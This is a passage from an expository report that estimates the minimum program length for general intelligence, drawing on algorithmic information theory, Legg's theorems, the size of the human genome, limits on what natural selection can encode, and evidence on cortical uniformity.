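Hutter lists other weaknesses. AIXItl rejects a good program that can't justify its choices with a proof. It may also switch programs in the middle of a plan, which he compares to taking over another player's half-finished game of chess. A robot that starts with no knowledge may drain its battery before it learns to recharge it. Animals survive while they learn through reflexes, innate behaviour and, in some species, a protected childhood.

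AIXItl is therefore strong evidence about program length but almost no evidence about what anyone could build. It also doesn't meet the working definition of general intelligence, which requires the finished system to be efficient.

### Levin search and the fastest program for a task

Levin search is an older short program with a similar guarantee, which *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) dates to 1973. It works on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs programs side by side, in the same search that explains the exchange rate in Levin complexity, and stops when one prints a correct answer. If some program of ℓ bits solves the problem in T steps, including the check, Levin search needs at most about 2^ℓ × T steps.

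The multiplier 2^ℓ stays the same as the numbers to be factored get larger. Computer scientists therefore say that Levin search is as fast as the best possible method "up to a constant". For a method 1,000 bits long, the constant is again about 10³⁰¹.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduced the factor to 5. His algorithm spends a tenth of its time searching for proofs that some program solves the task within a certain time bound, a tenth working out those bounds, and the rest running the program that currently looks fastest. If an undiscovered method for multiplying large tables of numbers beats all the known ones, Hutter's algorithm would eventually run at no less than about a fifth of that method's speed, even if nobody ever discovered it.

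It follows that the fastest program for a task is also among the shortest that provably perform it. A longer program can save only a fixed number of steps, but that number grows as 2 to the power of the length of the proof that the algorithm has to find. For a proof of 10,000 bits, less than a page of text, it is more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ steps. Hutter calls the bounds "tremendous" and presents the result partly as a warning against ignoring constants. A mind that has to act within a human lifetime might therefore work only if its program is longer.

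### Legg's theorem

The case against short programs comes from Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He asks whether a computable method could have anything like the power and simplicity of Solomonoff's. Legg defines a predictor as a program that takes any finite string of zeros and ones and always halts with a guess at the next symbol. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. Legg allows the predictor unlimited time, memory and data.

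He first shows that every predictor fails completely on some sequence. The sequence is easy to build:

1. Run the predictor on the empty string. If it guesses 0, write down 1, and if it guesses 1, write down 0.
2. Run it on the symbol written so far, and write down the opposite of its guess.
3. Run it on both symbols, write down the opposite again, and continue in this way forever.

Each symbol in the sequence is the opposite of the predictor's guess, so the predictor is wrong at every step. Suppose a predictor guesses 0 at the start and afterwards always guesses that the last symbol will repeat. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence begins with 1; its next guess is 1, so the next symbol is 0. The result is 101010…, which is easy to predict. A better predictor would detect the alternation, but the same construction produces another sequence that defeats that predictor too. Random guessing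 doesn't help much, because the construction can always choose the symbol that the predictor is less likely to guess.

The program that writes this sequence consists of the predictor and a few instructions that run it and reverse its guesses. If those instructions take c bits, then

K(sequence) ≤ K(predictor) + c.

The theorem follows in two lines. Suppose that a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It doesn't learn the sequence built against it, so that sequence must have a complexity greater than n. But the complexity of that sequence is at most K(predictor) + c, and therefore

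K(predictor) > n − c.

A predictor that learns to predict every sequence with complexity up to a million bits must be about a million bits long, even with unlimited running time.

Legg also shows that a predictor doesn't need to be much longer than n bits. His example stores the number of programs of up to n bits that go on printing forever. It runs all the programs of up to n bits side by side until that many have printed enough symbols. It can then ignore programs that get stuck and predict from one whose output fits the data. For n = 1,000, the stored number takes about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the code has a fixed length.

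Nearly all of this predictor's length therefore encodes the answer to a halting problem rather than general knowledge about the world, which a predictor can often learn from the data. For example, a simple predictor can learn any sequence that repeats a block of random symbols, even if the block is a billion symbols long. It only has to detect the repetition, although the sequence then has a complexity of about a billion bits.

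Legg's second theorem concerns proof. For any formal system of mathematics, there is some number m such that the system can't prove of any particular predictor that it learns all sequences of complexity up to n, if n is greater than m. Suppose that such a proof existed. A short program could go through all proofs in order, stop at the first one of this kind, and print the predictor that it was about. The program would need only the rules of the system and the number n, which takes roughly log₂ n bits. It would print a predictor that by the first theorem has a complexity of about n, and for large n this is a contradiction. (Legg states the theorem for consistent systems, but the argument also needs the system's theorems about predictors to be true.)

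He estimates that m is "in the order of 1000" for reasonable choices of system and language, but gives no calculation. The figure is plausible, because a program that searches for proofs about predictors would resemble the 230-state machine for ZFC, which takes about 4,500 bits. So the threshold is probably no more than several thousand bits.

Legg concludes that beyond some point researchers will have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment. But the second theorem doesn't rule out building such a predictor or proving more modest results about it.

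### The sequences that force a predictor to be long

Lemma 6.2 in Legg's paper changes what his first theorem means for real minds. People sometimes cite the theorem as proof that intelligence must be complex. Legg encourages this reading when he extends the result to agents, which have to predict their rewards, and concludes that very powerful agents are necessarily complex. When Legg and colleagues restate the theorem two years later, they omit the lemma and conclude that there is no hope for a practical learning algorithm "powerful enough to learn any computable data", which is true if "any" is taken literally.

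According to the lemma, a single predictor of fixed length learns every sequence, however complex, that some program can generate fast enough, meaning that from some point on the program prints its nth symbol within 2ⁿ steps. After seeing n symbols, the predictor goes through a list of every program of up to n bits and runs each for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It takes the first program whose output matches the data and predicts that program's next symbol. Wrong programs earlier in the list eventually fail to match, and the predictor settles on one that is right.

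The time limit allows extremely long computations. Suppose that a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second needed the whole age of the universe to compute each symbol of a sequence. The sequence would still be within the limit from its 126th symbol on, because 2¹²⁶ is more than 126 times the 4 × 10³⁵ steps that the computer performs in that time. Legg notes that the limit can be raised further, to 2 to the power of 2ⁿ or an even faster-growing function. A predictor therefore has to be long only for sequences that are practically impossible to compute.

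The lemma doesn't contradict the theorem. The fixed predictor takes about 2²ⁿ⁺² steps by the nth symbol. The sequence whose symbols are always the opposite of its guesses takes at least as long to compute, so it falls outside the limit of 2ⁿ. The same reasoning gives a version of the theorem that includes time. Roughly, a predictor that learns every sequence that a program of up to ℓ bits can compute in up to T steps per symbol must either be longer than ℓ bits or take more than T steps per symbol. Otherwise the sequence built against it would be within both limits. A powerful predictor can therefore be short, but only if it takes many steps per symbol.

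The theorem also sets a standard that no person meets. A program of a few hundred bits can print a sequence whose kth symbol takes a number of steps to calculate equal to an exponential tower of k tens. If the calculation has no shortcut, no person could learn to predict the sequence. The theorem therefore shows that general intelligence needs a long program only if we define general intelligence in a way that excludes people.

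Even without the lemma, the theorem wouldn't rule out a program short enough to print in a book. It allows for a five-million-bit program that can learn nearly every sequence with a complexity of up to five million bits.

The fixed predictor is still not a good model of a mind. By the 100th symbol it needs about 10⁶⁰ steps for one prediction, as many as the whole evolutionary tournament. It also learns slowly. If the right program is a million bits long, the predictor can't try it until it has seen a million symbols, and it may then have to eliminate a vast number of earlier programs one mistake at a time. Learners that rely on a single best hypothesis can do much worse than those that combine all the hypotheses. For a source with a starting weight of 2^(−1000), the bounds given by Legg and colleagues on total error are about 700 for the combined method and more than 10³⁰⁰ for the single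 hypothesis. Such extreme cases exist, although the actual error is often much smaller. The lemma shows that a general predictor doesn't have to be long, but leaves open whether a short one can be fast and learn from a reasonable amount of data.

### Program length as a function of computation

Whether intelligence has a short program therefore depends on how much computation the program may use. Let k(x, y) be the length of the shortest program that reaches intelligence x, as measured by some fixed test, in at most y steps of computation. The test could be a sample of the environments in Legg and Hutter's formula or any other broad set of tasks. For a given x, k can only fall or stay level as y increases, because any program that stays within a smaller limit on computation also stays within a larger one.

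The two ends of the curve are fairly well understood. If y is unlimited, AIXItl suggests that k is at most a few hundred thousand bits for any level that a program can reach and justify by proof, including the human level if some program reaches that. If y is too small, no program reaches x. When y is just large enough, a program has no time to work anything out and may have to contain most of the information it uses.

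A simple argument limits how high the curve can be in between. Suppose a finished system of a million bits reaches human level. A seed program could leave out the last b bits, try all 2^b possible endings, run each through the test and keep the best. The test would have to be long enough that no program could pass it by storing the answers. Each bit that the seed leaves out doubles the computation.

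| Bits left out of a million | Endings to try |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ |
| 10,000 | about 10³⁰¹⁰ |
| 1,000,000 | about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ |

If a test takes a billion steps, the computer in the earlier examples could try about 4 × 10²⁶ endings in the age of the universe, which is enough to leave 88 bits out of the program. The code for the search and the test would take more than 88 bits, so blind search is useless for shortening a program in practice, although in theory it can shorten any program to almost nothing. A short seed that is practical to run has to use a method in which partial successes guide later attempts, as in natural selection and most machine learning. No known theorem gives the shape of the curve for such methods.

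Speed priors are an attempt to make Solomonoff's method more realistic. They give a program of ℓ bits that takes T steps a weight of about 2^(−ℓ)/T, so that time counts against it as well as length, with the same trade-off as in Levin complexity. A computer can calculate these weights as accurately as one likes, because the programs it hasn't reached after a long search can add very little to the total. The change also reduces accuracy only slightly. By the halving argument above, if a 1,000-bit program takes 10⁶⁰ steps to print a sequence, a predictor with these weights makes at most about 1,199 mistakes instead of 1,000. But a direct calculation that includes the right program can still take about 2¹¹⁹⁹ steps, which is far too many to carry out in practice.

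No-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out general learning methods of any length. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) discusses a version for classification, in which a learner sees the correct labels for some items and guesses the rest. If there are two possible labels and every way of labelling the items is equally likely, every method guesses wrong half the time on average. The labels it has seen carry no information about the others, because every way of labelling the others is still equally likely.

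The weak point is the assumption that all labellings are equally likely. Almost all labellings have no pattern, for the same reason that almost all long strings have no short program. Lattimore and Hutter point out that under this assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would give no reason to expect a blue sky tomorrow. When they use Solomonoff's weights instead, some methods do better than chance. Their proof relies on very simple patterns, such as "every item has the label 1", whose probability doesn't shrink as the number of items grows. They call this result "extremely weak" because it shows only that the error is below one half, not by how much.

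A no-free-lunch theorem shows that a learner needs some assumption about which patterns are likely, but not that a general learner must be a collection of special methods. The assumption "prefer short programs" takes almost no space to write down, but acting on it directly is far too slow. More specific assumptions make the program longer but can save an enormous amount of searching. A hint that rules out half of the candidates adds about one bit to the program and halves the search. The innate reflexes that keep an animal from starving before it has learned to eat are hints of this kind.

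In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter rejects the common view that intelligence can't be condensed into a few formulas. But he accepts that in practice designers should supply special-purpose methods from the start, "probably many of them", to reduce computation. The practical system would then be an ensemble intelligence, even though the theory behind it is compact.

He also raises the possibility that evolution has stored the results of an immense calculation in our genes, perhaps something like Chaitin's omega. Omega itself would be useless for this in practice, but it is harder to dismiss Hutter's more general worry that evolution towards intelligence from even a cleverly designed short program "could be too slow". The information that evolution has already gathered would then be indispensable.

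Existing minds provide some points in the middle of the curve. Large language models, which have short training code and long lists of learned weights, may provide some at lower or more uneven levels of ability. Humans are the only undisputed example at the human level, and the genome is the easiest part of their specification to measure.

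## What the size of the human genome shows

The human genome is a string of about three billion base pairs, each of them one of four chemical letters. Picking one letter out of four takes two bits, so the whole string can hold at most

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits,

which is 750 million bytes. Published figures range from 700 to 800 megabytes because people round differently and disagree about how many bytes make a megabyte. (Everyone has two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the copies differ at only about one letter in a thousand.) This much information would fill about 1,200 books of 300 pages.

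The genome is too long to print in a book, but it is small by the standards of modern software. Franz (2015), in *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, notes that it fits on a compact disc and is much smaller than Microsoft Office or the Oracle database. Several people have argued that the part relevant to intelligence is much smaller still.

### From 750 million bytes to 11,000

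In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, Kurzweil estimated that the genome contains 23 million bytes of useful information after removing redundancies such as Alu, a sequence that occurs hundreds of thousands of times. By 2010 his estimate was 50 million bytes. According to Ganapati's *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, he assigned about half of that to the brain, which gives 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code.

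Kurzweil calls the reduction to 50 million bytes lossless compression, meaning a computer could recover the original exactly. Removing repeats can't save nearly that much. The Alu sequence is about 300 letters long, so even a million copies make up only a tenth of the genome. Repeats of all kinds make up roughly half, and removing them entirely would still leave about 375 million bytes. The copies have also mutated separately, so a compressor has to record their differences. Good DNA compressors need about 1.6 bits per letter, or 600 million bytes for the whole genome.

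There is a better argument for a figure near 50 million bytes. A program for a capable human doesn't need the letters that make no difference to the result. Selection tends to remove mutations in the letters that do matter, so those parts of the genome change unusually slowly. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, put the share of the human genome under detectable selection at less than 15 percent, citing a 2014 paper whose own estimate is 8.2 percent. These shares amount to about 112 million and 62 million bytes. The true information content could be lower, since different sequences can often do the same job, or higher, since selection too weak to detect at any single letter may still add up over a large part of the genome.

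Kurzweil's next step, attributing half of the genome's information to the brain, is a guess. A program for a mind doesn't need the instructions for building a liver, but many genes that build the brain also work in other organs.

Franz quotes a more drastic reduction by Berglas from 2008. About 1.5 percent of the DNA codes for proteins, perhaps 10 percent of that has to do with intelligence, and humans and chimpanzees differ in about 1 percent of it:

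715 megabytes × 1.5% × 10% × 1% ≈ 11 kilobytes.

The error could easily be larger than Franz allows, which is one or two orders of magnitude, "but hardly more". If 8.2 percent of the genome is under selection, at least four fifths of that lies outside the protein-coding part, and much of it controls when and where cells make each protein. The 10 percent is another guess. The last factor also omits the positions of the differences, and including them makes the result about five times larger.

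A more basic problem with the chimpanzee comparison is that the figure describes only a change to an ape's brain. Similarly, an update to a word processor may be only 11 kilobytes long when the word processor itself is much longer. The figure bears on how much evolution had to add once an ape's brain existed, but it gives no estimate of the length of a program that starts from nothing.

| Estimate | Bytes | 300-page books | Main weakness |
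|---|---|---|---|
| Whole genome | 750 million | 1,200 | includes DNA with no apparent function |
| Under selection, at 15 percent | 112 million | 180 | may miss weak selection |
| Under selection, at 8.2 percent | 62 million | 100 | may miss weak selection |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 50 million | 80 | removing repeats doesn't save this much |
| Kurzweil, brain only | 25 million | 40 | the half is a guess |
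| Berglas, coding DNA for intelligence | 1.1 million | 2 | omits control regions; the 10 percent is a guess |
| Berglas, difference from chimpanzees | 11,000 | 5 pages | describes a change, not a brain |

Only the first row is a firm limit on what the genome can hold. About a hundred books is a reasonable estimate of the part that matters, and the lowest figures deserve little weight.

### The genomic bottleneck

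A full list of the brain's connections would take up far more space than the genome has, as the neuroscientist Anthony Zador shows in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so naming the neuron at the far end of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits. Listing all 10¹⁴ connections would therefore take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Recording the strength of each connection would add a few more bits per connection.

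*Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) gives the much larger figure of 10²² bits, the size of a table recording whether each possible pair of neurons is connected. Only about one pair in a hundred million is connected, so a list of the connections would be far shorter.

A genome can hold a complete list of the connections in a very small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a full table of their connections takes about 90,000 bits. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) put the capacity of the worm's genome at about 200 million bits in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, enough to store the table two thousand times. The human genome is only about thirty times larger than the worm's, but the human brain has over 300 million times as many neurons.

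Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. He concludes that the genome of a large-brained animal must specify rules for making connections, because it can't list them all. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is very short but can wire up a grid of any size. Other rules use molecules on the surface of cells, so that a growing nerve fibre connects only to cells with the right marker. Shuvaev and colleagues have since trained artificial networks through such a bottleneck.

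Rules alone add almost nothing to Kolmogorov complexity, however many neurons they apply to. If the wiring of an adult brain takes around 10¹⁵ bits to describe, nearly all of those bits must come from chance and experience. Kurzweil similarly says in *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT* that the genome specifies processes that begin with a lot of randomness and then organise themselves as the person encounters the world.

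The bottleneck therefore limits how much of the wiring evolution can have designed. But a hundred books' worth of information has room for many specialised rules, so evolution needn't have designed a single general learning method. Zador thinks most animal behaviour is innate. He cites two species of deer mice that dig different kinds of burrow. The young dig the burrow of their own species even when mothers of the other species raise them.

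### What Kurzweil and Myers disagreed about

Kurzweil presented his estimate of a million lines of code at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of technology, in August 2010. The biologist PZ Myers responded with *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. The exchange that followed is still a good guide to the objections, although part of it was about things Kurzweil hadn't said.

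One of these was the date. The version of Ganapati's report on the website Gizmodo said that reverse-engineering the brain might be "only a decade away". Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades. *How to Build a Brain Wrong* (Rennie, 2010) quotes the Wired version of the report as saying "just two decades away", which supports Kurzweil. Myers answered that the timescale had never been his point. His first post opens with the ten-year prediction and ends with predictions for 2020, but his argument about the genome doesn't depend on either.

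The other was the purpose of the calculation. Myers thought Kurzweil was proposing that researchers could derive a simulation of the brain from the genome. This was a natural reading, since the report said that a million lines might be enough "to simulate the human brain". Kurzweil replied that the genome figure was only one of several arguments against the idea that a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He agreed that reverse-engineering the brain requires studying it.

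There is still disagreement about whether a small genome shows that the brain's design is simple. Myers rejects the premise that the genome contains the design. He describes the genome as data and the organism's development as the program that uses it. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids that helps control cell growth. Its effect depends on several other proteins, and biologists had to discover that effect by experiment because they couldn't deduce it from the sequence.

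Myers (2010) puts the objection more generally in a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*. He argues that the size of a seed doesn't limit the complexity of the process it starts if later interactions keep adding information. He compares Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and announces how little information it takes to create Microsoft Word.

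Myers is right that the genome alone doesn't limit the information in an adult brain. But when a cell's own molecules interact by fixed rules from a known start, the interactions add almost no Kolmogorov complexity, only running time and logical depth. Microsoft Word does add information to a processor, because programmers outside the processor wrote it, so it is comparable to what a person learns. Kurzweil had already allowed for learning. Ganapati reports him as saying that even a perfect simulation of the brain would do nothing until someone trained it.

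Kurzweil wrote that the genome limits the information in the brain before the brain interacts with its environment. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a post on the blog Neurologica, objects that no brain exists before that interaction. The visual cortex needs visual input to develop properly, and the language areas need exposure to language. The post also rejects his argument that the cortex is simple because it repeats one module about a billion times, on the grounds that each copy has different connections to the rest of the brain.

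The inequality for seed programs makes it easier to see what each objection is about. With the genome as the seed,

K(brain) ≤ length of genome + length of decoder + length of data + a constant.

The decoder is whatever turns DNA into a working body. Kurzweil counted only the first term, so his conclusion depends on the size of the others.

### How long is the decoder?

*The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* describes genomic "encoding" as a metaphor that holds only when the environment outside the genome is normal. Cells, a womb and the laws of physics together act as the language in which the genome is written, so the language constant could be large, as it would be in a language where one letter stands for a mind.

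Physics probably isn't such a language. The equations that govern atoms and molecules fit on a page. The values of the measured constants in them could happen to favour brains, but physics has only about thirty fundamental constants, and physicists know none of them to much more than a dozen digits, or about 40 bits. Unless brains depend on digits that nobody has measured, the constants can contribute only about 1,200 bits.

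The information in the fertilised egg beyond its DNA is harder to estimate, but it has to be included because every cell inherits working machinery from an earlier one. Recording the position of every atom in the egg would take far more bits than the genome holds. But heat constantly rearranges the molecules and development still succeeds, so a pseudorandom generator could supply most of those details. Suppose development depends only on the amounts of 20,000 kinds of protein, each recorded to ten bits in a hundred parts of the cell. That would take 20 million bits, or 2.5 million bytes. This rough estimate could be far too low, but it would have to be about 25 times larger to equal the information in the DNA under selection, using the 8.2 percent figure. The genome also contains the instructions for making those proteins, so much of the egg's machinery is already counted.

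The womb supplies food, oxygen, warmth and some chemical signals. It probably doesn't supply much of the brain's design, since a chick develops a working brain inside a closed shell that lets in little more than heat and air. The hen puts hormones and other substances into the egg, but she too developed from a chicken genome.

So the language constant is probably no more than a few million bytes if running time doesn't matter, because a program could then simulate the egg and its surroundings atom by atom. If the program has to be fast, the decoder may need to be much longer, and Myers's point about proteins is a strong one here. A gene specifies a chain of amino acids, and physics folds the chain into its working shape without the genome having to specify how. A computer has to calculate the shape. AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind that largely solved this problem for single chains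 in 2020, contains about 93 million learned numbers. At two bytes each, they take up more space than all the DNA under detectable selection, and AlphaFold 2 predicts only a protein's shape, not what it does in a cell.

A program for intelligence might not need proteins, though. The blog post *Complexity of Intelligence* (2010) says that a brain simulation would probably take more than 50 million bytes, but that a program with roughly the same abilities would almost certainly fit in that space. It treats DNA, as cells read it, and ordinary computer code as two languages. DNA is very well suited to specifying folded proteins and self-copying cells, because life depends on them directly, but there is no similar reason for it to be especially good at specifying intelligence. If it isn't, an intelligent program should take about the same number of bytes in either language.

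This is a good answer to the claim that the genome shows nothing, but "almost certainly" is too strong. Evolution could only use designs that were easy to express in DNA. Living cells grow towards chemical signals, stick to only some neighbours, and adjust to how often they are active. A brain that relied on these behaviours might have a short description in DNA and a much longer one in code. Programmers can write short rules with similar effects, but nobody has shown that such rules are enough.

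### What the newborn learns

A newborn human is not yet generally intelligent, so the data term can't be zero, and it may be enormous. By common estimates, a human eye sends the brain about ten million bits a second. Over twenty years of waking life, that is about 4 × 10¹⁵ bits, which happens to be close to Zador's figure for the wiring. Much of this input is repetitive, and a brain keeps only a small part of it, but experience could still supply a lot of the detail that the genome can't.

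This objection refutes the claim that the genome contains a complete adult mind. It is weaker against the claim about the seed, because a computer program can also learn from data. Other animals show that a small seed can do a lot with little experience. Zador points out that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. But humans spend unusually long learning, and this report is about their kind of general ability.

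Culture adds a great deal to the program's running time but little to the length of the seed. Children learn language, arithmetic and writing from other people, and a person who grew up without any of these might do badly on a test of general intelligence. But earlier people with much the same genome invented them. Culture came mostly from many copies of the program running together for thousands of generations, along with whatever information the physical world and historical accidents contributed.

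A short program producing intelligence without outside data would also need to generate a world for its learners. Simulating that world in enough detail could take far more computation than the learning.

### How many bits selection can write

We can also estimate how much information evolution has put into the genome from the rarity of genomes that work. Suppose that one random genome in 2ᴰ would produce a creature with some ability. As in the simulated evolution, a seed could then probably consist of a pseudorandom generator, a decoder and a lucky starting number of about D bits. Selection had to supply about D bits too, unless our ancestors were extraordinarily lucky. If selection adds information slowly, D can't be very large.

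In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky tried to calculate the most information that natural selection can add in each generation. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to reproduce, selection keeps one child in eight, which amounts to three bits of information. For mammals, he put the limit at about one bit per generation in total across the entire gene pool.

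Selection also has to remove new copying errors. Yudkowsky used the old principle of "one mutation, one death", which holds that each harmful mutation eventually causes one death, whether its effect is large or small. Mammals make about one error per 10⁸ letters per generation. He concluded that one bit of selection could protect at most about 10⁸ letters, so the meaningful part of the human genome had to fit into 25 million bytes.

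Scott Aaronson objected in the comments that Yudkowsky was using "bit" in two senses. If a programmer lets most of a program arise at random and corrects it only K times, the finished program may contain far more than K useful bits, because the corrections can make use of the random parts. Yudkowsky accepted that the number of working letters can grow faster than one per generation, but replied that selection still has to protect every working letter from errors.

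His own simulation then failed to show the limit, and he added a warning to the post asking people not to cite the calculation. A summary on the forum LessWrong explains the mistake. Even if it takes a death to remove a mutation, one death can remove many mutations at once. If the average animal carries N harmful mutations and mating is random, some animals carry about √N more than others. Removing the half of the population with the most mutations therefore lowers the average by around √N. With an error rate of u per letter, a genome of G meaningful letters gains Gu new errors per generation, and selection can keep up as long as Gu is no more than about √G. So G can be as large as about 1/u². For u = 10⁻⁸ this is 10¹⁶ letters, more than three million times the length of the human genome. This estimate assumes perfect selection, which no real population has, but there is still no basis for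 the 25-million-byte limit.

The physicist David MacKay had already found a similar effect for the speed of evolution. In a 2003 textbook, he compared populations that vary only through mutation with populations that also mix their parents' genes. With mutation alone, a population gains at most about one bit of information per generation. With mixing as well, it can gain on the order of √G bits, where G is the number of bits in the genome that matter. If G is 10⁸, this is about 10,000 bits per generation. MacKay assumed that each gene contributes separately to fitness. Real genes often work only in combination, so the actual rate may be much lower.

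Hledík, Barton and Tkačik have since proved a more general limit. They measure information by how far selection shifts the likely outcomes of evolution away from what would happen without it. If selection completely fixes n letters, for example, it has supplied 2n bits. In a population of N individuals they show that

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C,

where C measures how much fitness varies among individuals, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction. Earlier work by Kimura and Worden had given a limit of about C, without the factor N. Selection can get near the higher limit only when it acts weakly on each of many genes. Strong selection on a single gene may gain as little as one bit per unit of C.

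Hledík and colleagues give an example with an effective population of 10,000 and a modest C of 0.03, which allows 2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, selection could add 6 × 10⁸ bits, a tenth of the genome's capacity. They think this probably didn't happen, because some selection was probably strong and some of it was later reversed.

The difference between the old and new limits matters most for the last stage of human evolution. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees at least five million years ago, or about 250,000 generations of twenty years. Selection could have added 250,000 bits (about 31 kilobytes, or 15 pages of a book) at one bit per generation, and about 30 books at 600 bits per generation. The lower figure is not far from Berglas's 11 kilobytes, but there is no longer a reason from population genetics to prefer it.

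These limits apply only to information in the genome. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that learning lets organisms get around the limit on how fast selection can transfer information from the environment.

### Running time, data and discovery

The genome gives an upper limit on the length of a seed, if the decoder counts towards the length and the learner has a world to learn from. It gives no lower limit, so a much shorter program for general intelligence could exist. Evolution doesn't make genomes as short as possible, and according to Zador, the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of ours.

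How long the program has to run depends heavily on the decoder. Ganapati quotes an IBM researcher's estimate that simulating a human brain takes at least 36.8 petaflops, or 3.68 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Twenty years at that rate comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which a computer performing 10¹⁸ a second could finish in under a year. Simulating a pregnancy atom by atom would take far longer. A baby contains over 10²⁶ atoms, and such simulations have to advance in steps of about a femtosecond, or 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. Even without quantum effects, nine months would take around 10⁴⁸ updates, and the same computer would need about two trillion times the age of the universe. We can estimate the length of the atom-by-atom program with some confidence, but a program that skips the chemistry and runs as fast as a brain may be longer or shorter, and we can't tell which from the size of the genome.

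The genome's length also does not measure how much data went into producing it. Zador describes evolution as an outer loop of learning around each animal's lifetime learning. The outer loop used the experience of quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years, and the genome contains only a small summary of the results.

A short program may still be hard to find. *Complexity of Intelligence* ends by noting that if the right program fits into 50 million bytes, there are 2^(400 million) candidates to try.

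## Whether the brain runs one general method or many special ones

The human genome is large enough to encode either one general learning method or thousands of specialised ones, so its size doesn't show which evolution produced. Brains provide better evidence, but researchers have disagreed about how to interpret it since before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

### Von Neumann and Minsky

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that a network of simplified neurons can carry out any behaviour that someone can describe completely in words. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture given at the 1948 Hixon Symposium, the mathematician John von Neumann asks how long such a description might be. Describing how to recognise an ordinary triangle is easy, but people also recognise triangles that have curved sides, have gaps in their outlines, or consist only of shading, so the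 description keeps growing. Recognising triangles is also a tiny part of what he calls visual analogy, the general ability to see that things look alike. A full description of that ability might take "thousands or millions or altogether impractical numbers of volumes", and he suggests that the simplest description could be the wiring of the visual brain itself.

Von Neumann's claim is about the finished system. He compares a definition of the ability with a map of the organ that has it, but he doesn't consider a description of how the organ grows and learns. He may therefore be right that visual analogy has no short definition, even if a short program can produce a brain that is good at it.

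Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, took a similar view of the whole mind. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described it as a large collection of small agents that work in different ways, none of them intelligent on its own. He thought the mind's power came from this diversity, not from any single principle.

### Mountcastle and the universal learning machine

The main evidence against Minsky comes from the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that does most of our complex thinking. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle noticed that its layers and cell types are much the same everywhere, and in 1978 he proposed that every area carries out the same basic operation. If so, the visual cortex handles vision because its input comes from the eyes.

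Cannell (2015) develops this into a theory of the whole brain in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. He proposes that people learn all their significant mental abilities and inherit only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits. He contrasts this with "evolved modularity", the view of many evolutionary psychologists that the mind consists of inherited programs for particular problems such as recognising faces or choosing a mate. The human primary visual cortex has about 200 million neurons, but Cannell sees no reason why it should need more genetic code than any other area, since growth can repeat one pattern as often as necessary. He also argues that evolution finds short solutions exponentially more easily than long ones, but this is true only of blind search.

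### Compact, ensemble and adaptable intelligence

*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, names the two positions. The compact hypothesis is that some efficient method works across real-world domains without being a combination of many narrow methods. The ensemble hypothesis is that a single general method either doesn't exist or is very inefficient, so general intelligence has to combine many narrow ones. A short program isn't necessarily compact in this sense. AIXI's program may be short, but the post doesn't count AIXI as compact because it works by combining a huge number of other programs.

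A commenter on the post objected that there are three possibilities:

- a single process that handles every task without changing internally
- a general process that builds special-purpose processes as it needs them
- a fixed set of special-purpose processes that can do little outside their own domains.

The post's author replied that the ensemble hypothesis was mostly meant to cover the general process that builds special ones. The distinction matters because a mind that inherits a thousand special skills needs a long seed program, while a mind that learns them may need only a short one.

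### How uniform the cortex is

Recent anatomical work supports a weaker version of Mountcastle's idea. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (Granier, Wilmes and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wiring of the cortex and concludes that the same broad cell types and connection patterns recur across areas and mammals, with some local exceptions. A few standard tables of which types connect to which can summarise most of the wiring. There is less support for Mountcastle's proposed unit, a narrow vertical column of cells. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026) notes that such columns lack clear boundaries and that their cells don't all respond alike.

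Neurons also differ between areas of the cortex. Feyerabend, Pommer and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic neuronal diversity as a substrate for cortical area specialization*, measured 483 neurons from 51 marmosets, small monkeys whose visual system resembles ours, to compare the primary visual cortex with part of the prefrontal cortex, which supports working memory and planning. A typical excitatory neuron needed 25 picoamperes of current to fire in the visual area and 85 in the prefrontal area. A typical neuron from one major inhibitory class needed more current in the visual area (175 picoamperes) than in the prefrontal area (about 78). These differences are evidence against strict uniformity, but not against a common design with different settings, because both areas had the same three broad classes of neuron.

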